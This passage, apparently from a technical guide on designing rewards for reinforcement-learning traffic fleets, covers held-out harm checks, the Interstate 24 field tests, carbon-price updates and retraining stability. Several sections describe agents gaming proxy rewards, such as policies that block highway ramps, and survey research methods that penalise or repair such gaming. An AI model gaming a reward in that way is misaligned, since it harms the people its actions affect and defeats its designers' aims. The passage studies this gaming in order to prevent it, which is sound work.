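The sweep also shows how sensitive the choice of route is to the chosen weight. If a designer priced a minute of delay at 22 cents, the weight would be so close to the break-even point between the street and the ring road that a small revision could move every van back to the street.

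### Other harms and other simulators

An agent can't game a measure that has no influence on its training, so designers should keep some measures of harm out of the reward function. In a traffic system, for example, they can record bus passengers' travel times, exhaust levels on each street, and the delay on each road on its worst day. They can decide what level of each measure counts as a failure before they see the results.

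Jayawardana and colleagues similarly checked each trained policy for three effects on traffic that the reward left out. The reward covered each car's speed, stops and emissions. To pass, a policy had to let at least as many vehicles through the intersection as human driving did. It also could not increase waiting at the previous intersection, including waiting by vehicles that congestion kept from entering the simulated road. Finally, the researchers increased the traffic arriving at each intersection to make sure the next one could absorb the extra flow. If every trained policy failed in a scenario, the simulation used human driving there.

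These checks kept harmful policies out of the results, but they were also used to help choose the policies. They are therefore not an independent test, because some policies will have passed by luck. The same study's safety measures, such as the time remaining before two vehicles would collide, come closer to an independent test. The researchers calculated them afterwards at 100 randomly chosen intersections and found the trained policies about as safe as human driving.

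Next, the designer should change the simulator without retraining the agent. Useful changes include a second emission model, heavier traffic, drivers who leave smaller gaps, and people who change their routes or make extra trips. In the three-road example, the policy would have passed a test in which human drivers kept to their habits, but it made traffic much worse once they responded to it.

### Recent methods for preventing gaming

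Researchers have since used the highway environment from 2022, and others from the same set, to test ways of preventing gaming. Many of these methods start with a reference policy that behaves acceptably, such as one that imitates human drivers. Laidlaw and colleagues' ORPO (2025) penalises the agent for departing from it:

Score = proxy reward − λ × distance from the reference policy

The distance compares how often the two policies take each action in each situation. Human drivers rarely block a ramp, so a policy that often blocks ramps is far from the reference. The weight λ sets how much this distance counts.

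Sometimes no weight λ on the distance penalty will rank a real improvement above both a safe policy and a gaming policy. Suppose the safe policy has a proxy reward of 10 and a distance of zero, the improvement earns 12 at a distance of 4, and the gaming policy earns 20 at a distance of 10. The improvement beats the safe policy only if λ is below 0.5, and the gaming policy only if λ is above about 1.33. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applied this test to small grid worlds, with ten training runs for each. In many cases, no weight ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both alternatives.

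Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent for the worst case. They assume the true reward has a known correlation with the proxy when the agent follows the reference policy. Many reward functions meet this condition, and the agent learns to do well under whichever one would give it the lowest score. In the highway environment and four others, their policies had better worst-case scores than ORPO and similar scores on the true reward.

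One would expect better worst-case scores from a method trained to raise them. The comparison also leaves out runs in which a policy entered situations that the reference policy never visits, although gaming may well occur there. The researchers report separately how often such runs occurred. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation. For the highway they used 0.3, the value that gave the best worst-case score.

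The researchers also tested a second version of the method, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its advantage shrank when they scored it on features missing from training, while the general version lost little. The general version is therefore the better choice for a designer who suspects that the list of harms is incomplete.

People can also correct the proxy directly. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on the proxy and ask a person whether a recording of that agent or one of the reference policy is better. They use the answers to correct the reward function, then repeat the process. The method keeps the correction small where the person's choice matches the proxy's ranking. Otherwise, it tends to lower the score of the recording the person judged worse,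 because most gaming comes from rewarding something too generously.

In three of the four environments, this method had a statistically significant advantage over every alternative at some stage of training. In the fourth, the highway, it matched ordinary learning from preferences after two rounds of corrections, but with more stable results. Longer training on the repaired reward did not hurt performance on the highway, but it eventually did in an insulin task. Even a repaired reward function therefore needs testing with stronger agents.

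A program with access to the true reward supplied all the preferences in these experiments. Real people would have to notice the ten cars on the ramp, and they could not tell from a video that one van emits more soot than another, so the recordings would also have to show estimated exposure to exhaust.

Penalising the agent for departing from human driving also discourages it from reducing social side effects such as congestion and pollution, which human drivers already cause.

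### Penalties that need no list of harms

Some methods try to protect people without naming each harm. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for leaving the environment in a state where others can still achieve their goals. At every step except the last, the agent receives its ordinary reward, multiplied by a weight α₁. At the last step it receives:

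α₁ r₁ + γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the state the agent leaves behind. Each V is a guess about how well others could do from that state, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much others' prospects count.

The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen that two agents use in turn. They compared it with no extra reward and with a method based on earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues, which considers only what the first agent itself could do next. The table shows the extra steps for the first agent, then for the second:

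| Task | No extra reward | First agent's own abilities | Other agents' abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the fridge | 0, second agent fails | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Cleaning up peanuts | 0, second agent fails | 1, second agent fails | 2, 0 |
| Returning the salt | 0, second agent fails | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Preheating the oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut task, the second agent has an allergy, but a first agent that accounts only for its own abilities wipes the kitchen down without disinfecting it. Likewise, a tall agent puts the salt on a shelf that a shorter agent takes longer to reach. A fleet designer could make the same mistake by judging a street's accessibility from the passenger seat, without considering someone who crosses it in a wheelchair.

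In another experiment, the first agent can leave with the only key to a factory. When α₂ is zero, it takes the key, and the next agent can't work. When α₂ is small and positive, it returns the key and loses little or no reward. At higher values, it also carries materials for the next agent, but it loses more reward by doing this than the next agent gains, so their average reward falls.

The agent's guesses about others can also encourage it to alter the environment. In a third experiment, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because a later visitor would otherwise cross the garden and the owner's loss would count as 200. The fence also makes that visitor's trip longer. People can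 make such changes themselves, for instance by closing a school street to through traffic, and may find this more reliable than teaching every vehicle to avoid it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues' agent also needs no list of side effects, because it learns penalties from human feedback. People disapprove of certain actions, and the agent learns to predict their disapproval in similar situations. This method suits harms that people can see at once, such as a dirty rug.

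None of these methods easily detects diffuse, delayed harms such as pollution. The considerate agent would need a model in which exhaust reduces what residents can do, perhaps by causing asthma years later. To build that model, someone has to know that exhaust matters, how it spreads and whom it reaches. The designer therefore still has to list exhaust, but in the model of the residents instead of the reward function.

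Choosing the baseline is also difficult. One version of the method penalises the agent only for making others worse off than they were at the start of a training run. If a truck weakens a road in autumn and the surface breaks up in winter, the broken road becomes the baseline for the next run, and no run is penalised for the damage. If designers measure from the day before the fleet arrived, they have to estimate how the road would have aged without the fleet.

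Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also note that wrong guesses about people may lead the agent to harm them, that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale, and that an agent might avoid the final penalty by never finishing its task. In their experiments, the other agents act only after the first has finished, whereas drivers and pedestrians use a street at the same time as the fleet. The method is most promising for harms that block somebody's next action, such as parking a van across a driveway.

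### Eco-driving in three simulated cities

Jayawardana and colleagues tried to estimate what a socially useful driving policy would achieve across whole cities (described for the public in MIT's *Eco-driving measures could significantly reduce vehicle emissions*, 2025). They simulated about 6,000 intersections with traffic lights in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco, in a million combinations of traffic, weather and vehicles.

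Reinforcement learning controlled only the acceleration of the automated cars. Fixed rules handled lane changes, a standard formula represented human drivers, and a search program chose the signal timings. Training a policy for each scenario would have taken too long, so the researchers divided the scenarios into 28 groups and trained two policies for each group, one with a heavier penalty for stopping. For each scenario, they chose the policy with the lowest emissions among those that passed the traffic checks.

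When every car used eco-driving, carbon dioxide emissions at intersections fell by 11–22%. When only 10% of cars did, the reduction was a quarter to a half as large, because human drivers behind a smoothly driven car also stop less. About 70% of the benefit came from 20% of the intersections.

These percentages apply only to driving around intersections. The researchers estimate that such driving accounts for 52% of the miles driven in the United States, and that the total saving would be 1.3–2.7% of national carbon dioxide emissions. According to MIT's article, idling could contribute as much as 15% of the emissions from land transport. That figure rests on a rough upper estimate in the paper, which covers needless acceleration as well as idling. To get it, the researchers took the average saving from 21 earlier studies, added one standard deviation and multiplied the result by the share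 of miles driven at intersections.

Jayawardana and colleagues call their result a lower bound, because better training could improve the policies and because they counted no benefit wherever a policy failed the checks. But the real benefit could also be smaller, because they assume that pedestrians and cyclists always follow the rules, that no car has to turn left across oncoming traffic, and that human drivers don't react in new ways to cars that slow down long before a red light. They ask for further study of such reactions.

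The simulations also leave out induced demand. The long-term estimates include official travel forecasts, but these don't change if eco-driving makes trips smoother or cheaper. If emissions are spread evenly over the miles driven, a cut of 11–22% at intersections lowers emissions per mile by about 6–11% overall. Between 6% and 13% more driving would then cancel the benefit. The study measured only carbon dioxide, so it doesn't show how much soot or nitrogen oxide people near the intersections would breathe.

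### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

A field test can include the reactions that simulations miss. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 automated cars into traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to try to damp stop-and-go waves. These waves form when drivers brake and those behind them brake harder. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), more than 60 researchers took part, and almost 300 roadside cameras recorded the traffic.

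*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) describes how reinforcement learning produced controllers for the cars. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) details one training setup for this highway. A simulated lead car repeats the recorded movements of a real one, and an automated car follows it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. The automated car has to smooth out the leader's changes of speed so that the drivers behind it use less energy. It is rare for a policy to be trained, as this one is, mainly to benefit other people.

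The simulation had only one lane, so no driver could cut into the gap that a smoother car leaves in front of it. Training used just four recordings, all with strong waves, in 50-second segments. The controller still worked on recordings it had not seen, but those came from the same road.

On the highway, energy use around the controlled cars was 15–20% lower, according to a summary of a Berkeley post, *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025). This is encouraging evidence that the effect can occur outside a simulator, but the figure applies only to nearby traffic, not the whole highway. The cameras recorded movement, so the energy figures presumably depend on a model of fuel use. Traffic close behind an automated car may also differ from other traffic for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as the lane or the time of day.

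A short test can't show whether smoother traffic attracts more drivers. People change their commutes over months and move house over years, and they had no reason to do either for a temporary test of 100 cars.

### Learned speed limits on the same highway

A second system on Interstate 24 has run for much longer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment…*, trained agents to set the speed limits on 67 electronic signs along 17 miles of the road. The system started on March 8, 2024, and made about 35 million decisions in its first six months.

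The researchers introduced the system in stages. They trained eight agents on a simulated seven-mile stretch, then tested the same policy with 34 agents on a longer one, with more bottlenecks and different shares of drivers obeying the signs. Next they fed live traffic data to the agents without letting them control the signs, and adjusted the software until its decisions looked right. They gave the agents control of the signs only after that.

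They also added limits that the policy could not override. American rules allow a drop of at most 10 miles an hour from one sign to the next when traffic slows, so if the next sign shows 40, the software removes 60 and 70 from the agent's options. Further safety rules can replace the agent's decision. The learned policy made up to 98% of the decisions without such intervention. A sharp fall in this share on a new road would be an early warning that training had not covered the conditions there.

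The learned policy was 14% better at correctly warning drivers of slow traffic ahead than an earlier algorithm on the same highway, and it responded to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay. In preliminary figures, the crash rate fell by 26% and the rate of secondary crashes, those that follow an earlier crash, fell by 50%.

The crash figures are weaker evidence for reinforcement learning. They cover the speed limit system as a whole, so they don't separate the effect of the learned policy from the benefit of having variable limits at all. They also compare one year with another, and traffic, weather and roadworks may have changed in between. Suppose crashes fell by 10% over the same period on a similar highway without the system. If Interstate 24 would otherwise have followed the same trend, its crash rate would have dropped from 100 to 90, and the system would account only for the further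 drop from 90 to 74, or about 18%.

The reward function covers congestion warnings, smooth slowdowns and high speed limits when the road is clear. It has no term for exhaust, noise or traffic that leaves the highway for local streets. Sensors in nearby neighbourhoods could show whether the system affects those areas.

### Releasing a fleet with a comparison group

After a trial in which a fleet's software only recommends routes, a city could let the fleet operate on randomly chosen days and compare other people's travel times on days with and without it. Random choice matters because an operator who picks the days may pick quiet ones.

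Small harms take a long time to detect this way. Suppose the average travel time in a district varies by 10% from day to day, and the fleet makes other drivers' trips 1.7% longer, as in Ingolstadt. The city would need about 277 days with the fleet and 277 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. With 20 districts that vary independently, about two weeks with the fleet and two without would be enough.

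Running the fleet on alternate days can't reveal induced demand or the decline of a street market, because people don't reorganise their lives around a service that runs every other day. To measure these effects, the city has to let the fleet operate continuously in some districts and keep it out of others for a year or more. The comparison districts should not border the ones with the fleet. If the fleet pushed traffic into them, delays there would rise too, and the city would underestimate the harm.

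A good result from a small fleet also may not hold for a large one. In the eco-driving simulations, the set of intersections in the top fifth for benefits changed considerably as more cars took part. Longer green lights were associated with smaller benefits when few cars used eco-driving, but with larger benefits when all of them did. The operator should therefore expand in steps, repeat the measurements at each fleet size, and agree with the city beforehand on how much harm would require a return to the previous size.

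## Keeping measures and weights up to date

A fleet can pass every test before release and still do more harm a few years later under the same reward function. Official prices change, operators buy different vehicles, other people adjust to the fleet, and governments pass new laws. Each change makes a different part of the reward function outdated, so a designer who sees a problem has to find its cause before fixing it.

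### Four causes and their symptoms

| Cause | Example | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Official values change | An agency revises or withdraws its price for carbon | The source has a new edition, but traffic and emissions match the simulator |
| Physical relations change | The operator replaces diesel vans with electric ones | One vehicle on a test drive emits or weighs something other than the model predicts |
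| People respond to the fleet | Drivers move to roads that the fleet has left | Each vehicle matches the model, but traffic drifts from the forecast, mostly near the fleet and after a new release |
| Laws or priorities change | A government tightens a limit on soot | Measurements and forecasts still agree, but the fleet breaks a rule or residents object to results they used to accept |

If exhaust rises outside a school, either physical changes or people's responses could explain it. The operator can check by fitting one van with measuring equipment and driving it past the school. If the van emits more than the emission model predicts, the model is out of date. If it doesn't, the street probably has more traffic than the simulator assumes.

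An electric fleet makes several measures obsolete. The exhaust term drops to zero, so the agent is no longer penalised for driving past the playground, although tyres and brakes still shed particles there. Carbon emissions now depend on when the vans charge. If the weight of the batteries raises each axle load by 20%, road damage per pass roughly doubles under the fourth-power rule. A designer who updates only the exhaust figure will therefore underestimate the vans' pollution and road damage.

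### The US price of a tonne of carbon

The $190 a tonne in the two-route example is the social cost of carbon from EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). It is the money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. EPA used this figure for less than two years. For each federal value, the last column of the table gives the price per vehicle-minute of other people's delay above which the ring road is the better route for the van.

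| Period | Value of a tonne emitted in 2020 | Basis | Break-even price of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | $7 | Damage inside the United States | 20.4 cents |
| From February 2021 | $51 | Damage worldwide | 20.7 cents |
| EPA, from November 2023 | $190 | Damage worldwide, newer models, lower discount rate | 21.6 cents |
| From 2025 | None | Executive order and White House guidance | 20.3 cents if the designer uses zero |

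The $7 is in 2018 dollars and comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The same table lists $50 when damage in other countries is included, so most of the drop came from the decision to leave that damage out. The rise from $51 to $190 owed more to new research, though it also reflected a choice about how much to discount future damage. EPA's figure is $120 at a near-term discount rate of 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%.

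On January 20, 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group behind the $51 estimate and withdrew its work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In May, citing uncertainties, White House official Clark (2025) told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government no longer keeps a uniform estimate, and that even agencies required to count greenhouse gases should not put a money value on them. The next month, EPA proposed to repeal limits on carbon from power plants without pricing the climate damage, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*.

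EPA made a similar change for air pollution in January 2026. It stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, but said it would still count the emissions. It argued that its earlier figures had suggested more certainty than the science supported (Arnold & Porter, *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking*, 2026). Economists at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, disagreed. Their *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that the new analysis spends only six lines on the uncertainty in companies' costs.

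An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that "not monetizing" a health effect is different from not valuing it. An official can still read the emission figures and decide they are too high, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum gives a harm zero weight once its term is deleted. A designer who follows the agencies' example and drops the price has to replace it with something else, such as a limit.

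The legal limit on fine particles has outlasted the money value. EPA lowered it in 2024 from an annual average of 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. In June 2026, a federal appeals court refused to revoke the stricter standard (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*), and EPA has until early 2027 to put it into effect (Silva, 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*). A fleet designer should keep the penalty even on streets that already meet the standard, because expert reviews cited by Resources for the Future found no level of fine particles below which the risk of death disappears.

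By late 2026, the federal government had pulled back on the rules as well as the prices. EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February, and most of its standards for power plants ended on November 16 (GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). According to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*, it is still unclear whether the courts will accept a complete withdrawal from climate regulation. Some states are moving in the opposite direction. In *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, Pope (2026) reported in October that the Virginia governor's new energy plan includes language on the social cost of carbon.

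A designer could reasonably keep the 2023 schedule and record that it is no longer federal policy, because the government withdrew it without a new estimate of the damage. An economist who worked on the Biden administration's estimates would object. He argues in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* that the models can produce almost any number if analysts replace one reasonable assumption with another. He adds that large unmeasured risks still justify action, and that Britain replaced damage-based prices in 2009 with values that fit its emission targets. A fleet could do the same by limiting its total carbon and using the multiplier on that limit as the price.

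### Updating the terms that can change a decision

None of these changes would have moved the van. At 30 cents for a minute of others' delay, the ring road wins at every carbon price in the table. Because the ring road emits more carbon, setting that price to zero even increases its advantage, from 50 cents a trip to 58. Other updates matter more:

| Update | Ring road's advantage afterwards |
|---|---|
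| No change | $0.50 |
| Carbon price falls from $190 to zero | $0.58 |
| Price of road wear falls to zero | $0.47 |
| Operator's time costs 10% more | $0.35 |
| Price of others' delay falls from 30 cents to 27 | $0.32 |
| Price of local pollution falls to zero | $0.25 |
| Van delays others on the street by 6 vehicle-minutes instead of 8 | −$0.10 |

Only the last update changes the route. Retiming a few of the city's traffic lights could make that update necessary, and the change would not appear in any official handbook. The designer should therefore spend most of the updating budget on traffic measurements and check the carbon price once a year.

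The order would differ for another decision. In the earlier charging example, using 10 kilowatt-hours in hour B caused 3.7 kilograms less carbon dioxide than using them in hour A. If the electricity costs 50 cents less in hour A, the agent should wait for hour B only when carbon costs more than about $135 a tonne, so it would wait at $190 but not at $51. The terms that agencies now leave unpriced can also determine the decision on a public rule. EPA estimated that repealing the power plant standards would save $160 billion, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) puts the lost health benefits alone at more than twice that amount.

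For each harm term, a designer can multiply the largest plausible change in its weight by the difference in that harm between the two best options. If the product is smaller than the gap between the options' scores, that update alone can't change the decision. The calculation has to include the decisions with the closest scores that the fleet regularly faces, because an average trip may have no good alternative.

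### Re-evaluating a policy without retraining

The table above required no new driving. When the score is a weighted sum, the value of a policy is also a weighted sum:

Value = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + wₙψₙ

Each ψ is the expected discounted total of one feature, such as vehicle-minutes of delay, that the agent produces by following the policy. In 2017, André Barreto and colleagues called these totals successor features and used them to transfer learning between tasks. The policy's value is the dot product of the totals and the weights, so an operator that has stored the totals can compute an existing policy's value under new weights in a fraction of a second.

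The shortcut only works for harms the simulator recorded. If it never recorded noise, for example, the designer can't add a weight for noise later, so it makes sense to store totals for many more harms than the reward function penalises. The totals also depend on the discount factor. And the designer can't use them to calculate a penalty that depends on a threshold, such as one that starts when a street exceeds 12 grams of exhaust in an hour, unless the simulator recorded the excess as a separate feature.

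A dot product also can't find the new best policy, because that policy may take routes that no stored policy takes. But it can put an upper bound on how much the operator could gain by searching for one. Suppose the designer has trained the best policy for each of two delay prices. At 10 cents, the best policy takes the street at a full cost of $7.44. At 30 cents, it takes the ring road at $8.54. If the price becomes 20 cents, the street would cost $8.24 and the ring road $8.34.

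As the price rises, the cost of any fixed policy follows a straight line. The lowest available cost is the lower edge of all these lines, which can bend downwards but never upwards. At 20 cents, halfway between the two prices, the lowest cost must therefore be at least the average of $7.44 and $8.54, which is $7.99. Even a perfect policy would save at most 25 cents a trip compared with using the street, and the operator can decide whether that is worth a round of training and tests. The bound holds only if the two stored policies are the best ones at 10 and 30 cents.

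### Retraining, adjustable policies and stored sets

An operator that wants to respond to new weights has three main options:

| Method | When a weight changes | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The operator trains a new policy | Can find new behaviour | Slow, and the new behaviour needs full testing |
| Policy that takes weights as input | Someone enters the new weight | Responds at once | May do badly at weights that were rare in training |
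| Stored set of policies | The program picks the policy with the highest dot product | The operator can test each policy in advance | Can't find a better compromise |

The designer can make a policy adjustable by feeding the weights into the neural network alongside the traffic data and drawing new weights at random throughout training. Axel Abels and colleagues trained such networks in 2019 for tasks where priorities change over time. A policy that observes the current congestion toll works in much the same way. If training covered delay prices from 10 to 50 cents, the policy can't be relied on to choose sensible routes at 80 cents. Tests have to cover the whole range, especially near prices where many vans would switch routes at once.

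The main advantage of a stored set of policies is that it is easier to check. Barreto and colleagues also showed how to combine the stored policies. At each step, the program estimates the future totals that every stored policy would produce after each possible action, then takes the action with the highest value under the new weights. If the estimates are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored one. But it is a new policy that nobody has tested, so combining the policies loses the advantage of storing them.

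For a fleet, a small stored set of policies seems the best default. Public weights change only a few times a decade, which leaves time to retrain, and a city can examine five policies more easily than an adjustable network with endless settings. Adjustable policies suit quantities that change daily, such as tolls and electricity prices.

### Stored totals in a changed environment

All of this assumes that the same driving still produces the same totals. When only a conversion factor has changed, the operator can correct the totals without a simulator. If the new vans emit half as much per kilometre at every speed, the operator can halve the stored exhaust totals. Corrections are easier if the operator stores kilometres driven instead of grams emitted, broken down by street, hour and speed, because it can then apply any new emission model to the old record.

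This kind of correction doesn't work when traffic changes. The stored total for the ring road includes two vehicle-minutes of delay per trip. At 30 cents a minute, the street becomes the better route once that delay passes about 3.7 vehicle-minutes. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the delay that one more vehicle causes rises with the fourth power of traffic, so about 16% more vehicles on the ring road would be enough. The van's own trip would also take longer, so an even smaller increase would do. The dot product would still favor the ring road, because it multiplies correct weights by totals based on the old traffic.

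In this case, the operator needs new simulations, with new traffic counts and people who respond. It can get an early warning by comparing the stored totals with the fleet's actual totals each week. If drivers, vans and roads haven't changed, the two should differ only by chance.

### A fleet that changes its own training data

The extra vehicles on the ring road may be the fleet's own. An operator that trains its routing system on yesterday's traffic sends its vans to roads that were clear yesterday, which makes those roads busier. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Los Gatos, California, where routing software directed drivers to a shortcut that couldn't handle the traffic. It also describes predictive policing, in which police patrol the places where they have recorded the most arrests, so they record even more arrests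 there.

Economists have rejected the assumption that behaviour stays the same when its environment fundamentally changes since Robert Lucas's work in the 1970s, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's article. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt described this problem mathematically for machine learning and called it performative prediction. They asked whether repeatedly retraining on the data that the last model produced would ever stabilise.

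Repeated retraining may not settle into a stable pattern. Suppose an operator retrains every month, and each new policy sends 800 vans to the ring road minus half the previous month's number, because those vans appear in the data as congestion. Starting from 800, the monthly numbers are then 400, 600, 500 and 550, and they settle near 533. If the policy instead subtracts one and a half times the previous month's number, 320 vans would be a stable level, but starting from 330, the numbers are 305, 343, 286 and 371, and the swings keep growing.

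Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when the data react weakly enough to the model, given certain conditions on the shape of the training objective. In 2023, Debmalya Mandal, Stelios Triantafyllou and Goran Radanovic extended this to reinforcement learning, where the policy in use can change both the rewards and the dynamics. Their retraining converges if the designer adds a strong enough penalty on policies that concentrate on a few situations and actions. Real traffic may not satisfy the conditions of either proof, but the results suggest spreading vans over several routes and changing less at a time.

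In the unstable example, if the operator moved only halfway to the new target each month, the number of vans would go from 330 to about 318 and then to 321. The operator can do this by updating half the fleet or by training on an average of several months' data.

A system can settle down and still do badly. In the two-road example, the 1,000 selfish drivers all settled on the narrow road and wasted 5,000 minutes. Perdomo and colleagues likewise distinguish a stable model, which is best for the data it produces, from an optimal one, which is the best choice when you account for how the data will change. To look for an optimal model, a fleet designer needs a simulator in which people respond to each policy, or careful trials in a few districts.

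### An update procedure

Designers can give each reward function a three-part version number, such as 4.2.1, so that anyone can see how large a change was:

| Part of the number | Reason to raise it | Who authorises it | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A term or limit appears or disappears, or a change moves harm from one group to another | City or regulator | All, including a staged release |
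| Second | A new weight, proxy or model changes some decisions | A reviewer outside the design team, with notice to the city | Known behaviours, a range of weights, harms outside the reward function, then a staged release |
| Third | A value changes but no decision does | Designer | Recalculation with stored totals |

Under these rules, if an agency withdrew a carbon price, a company couldn't delete the carbon term from its reward function as a minor correction. It would need the city's agreement, even if the deletion didn't immediately change any van's route.

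A review should follow a new edition or withdrawal of an official source, a change in the law, a change in the fleet's vehicles or size, or a lasting gap between forecasts and measurements. For average delay, a gap of 10% over four weeks is a reasonable trigger. If delay varies by 10% from day to day and the days are independent, the four-week average varies by only about 2%, so false alarms would be rare.

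The review then goes through these steps:

1. The designer records the trigger and identifies which of the four causes is responsible.
2. If the environment hasn't changed, the designer recalculates the scores of all stored policies and lists the decisions that would differ. If it has, the designer updates the simulator first and runs the policies again.
3. If no decision would differ and retraining could gain little, the designer files the new value and keeps the current policy.
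4. Otherwise, the operator selects or trains a new policy and repeats the tests for that type of change.
5. The person with authority approves the change, having seen who gains and who loses from it.
6. The operator releases the new version to part of the fleet and keeps the old one ready.
7. The operator publishes a short note with the old value, the new value, the reason and the measured result.

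Gilbert and colleagues include conditions for revision in their Reward Reports. The old policy is a safe fallback only for a while, because people may have changed their habits since the operator last used it. For example, if drivers have filled the road that the vans left, sending the vans back could cause worse congestion than before. The operator should run the old policy through the updated simulator at every release.

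### Stale terms and constant revision

Failing to update one price in the reward function can change a fleet's behaviour. Suppose the operator raises the price of its own time with inflation every year but leaves the price of others' delay at 30 cents. Once a minute of the operator's time is priced above about 67 cents, the van returns to the street. At 3% inflation, that takes about ten years.

Constant revision causes problems too. An operator that retrained its vans for every federal carbon price since 2020 would have retrained them three times, for $51, $190 and zero, without changing the route in the example. Residents would have had three new versions to read. Each retraining could also have introduced new faults, and the traffic data might never have been stable for long enough to measure the last version's effect.

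Frequent reviews also give interested parties more chances to influence the result. The operator could get the street back without disputing the price of pollution or delay, by arguing that its own time is worth 70 cents a minute instead of 50, which sounds like an ordinary business matter. Residents near the ring road would have a reason to support it. When a decision is close, a small change in a defensible assumption can reverse it, so the fragility that the Center on Global Energy Policy's article finds in carbon prices applies here too.

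Formulas agreed in advance remove many of these chances. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists $190 for a tonne of carbon emitted in 2020, $210 for 2025 and $230 for 2030, so the value rises without a new decision. These values are in 2020 dollars. A fleet that enters $190 today is therefore using the value for 2020 emissions and has not adjusted it for inflation. A reward function can follow the schedule automatically and adjust every price for inflation by the same index.

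The city can then review methods and weights on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years, and hear from everyone together. Safety faults, new legal limits and large gaps between forecasts and measurements shouldn't wait that long. Emergency changes could expire after 90 days unless the city confirms them, so that they don't become a way around the review.

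## Keeping the reward function understandable

A city that reviews a fleet's weights every two years has to understand what it is approving. It may want to know what the reward function contains, which trade-offs it implies, or how a policy trained on it will behave. The delivery van's reward function is a list of prices. The ratios between those prices set the trade-offs, such as treating 1.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide as equivalent to a minute of other people's delay. The behaviour is which streets the van uses, and nobody can work that out from the prices alone.

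### Short formulas with surprising results

Even experts misjudge very short reward functions. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, but 53% of the experts wrote one whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted.

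Most of the experts had scored each situation by how good it seemed, whereas the agent maximises its total score over time. Suppose an expert awards 1 point for a step without hunger, 0.9 for a step with hunger but no thirst, and 0 for a step with both. If the food is five steps from the water, the best policy under these scores is never to eat, even though their order looks right. An agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking averages about 0.8 points a step, while one that travels between the two spends long stretches thirsty and averages only about 0.7.

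The same four numbers can also work well with one learning setup and badly with another. Booth and colleagues ranked reward functions by how well the trained agents did, and found that changing the discount factor, learning rate or algorithm produced largely uncorrelated rankings. To understand an agent's behaviour, a reader therefore needs to know the learning setup as well as the formula.

Muslimani and colleagues used this grid world in their study of 11 practitioners. When participants saw two reward functions and an expert's ranking of recorded runs, they picked the better function 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. When they also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, they picked correctly 93% of the time. One participant said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen", and residents who read five prices for a fleet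 are unlikely to find it easier.

A readable reward function also doesn't explain the neural network trained on it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) trained an agent for a simple war game with six kinds of reward, such as points for destroying enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones. The trained agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting friends even when it was attacking enemies. It had sometimes attacked at random during training, and its estimates still allowed for accidental hits on friends after the random attacks stopped. Reading the list of rewards would not have revealed this fault, because it came from the learning algorithm.

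### What each added term costs

A reward function with k terms implies k(k − 1)/2 exchange rates, one for each pair of terms. Five terms give 10 rates and twenty give 190. The designer can set all 190 by putting a dollar price on each of the twenty terms, but critics can object to any of the rates. A resident might accept the price of noise and the price of delay separately, and still be appalled by how much noise the fleet would make to save a minute.

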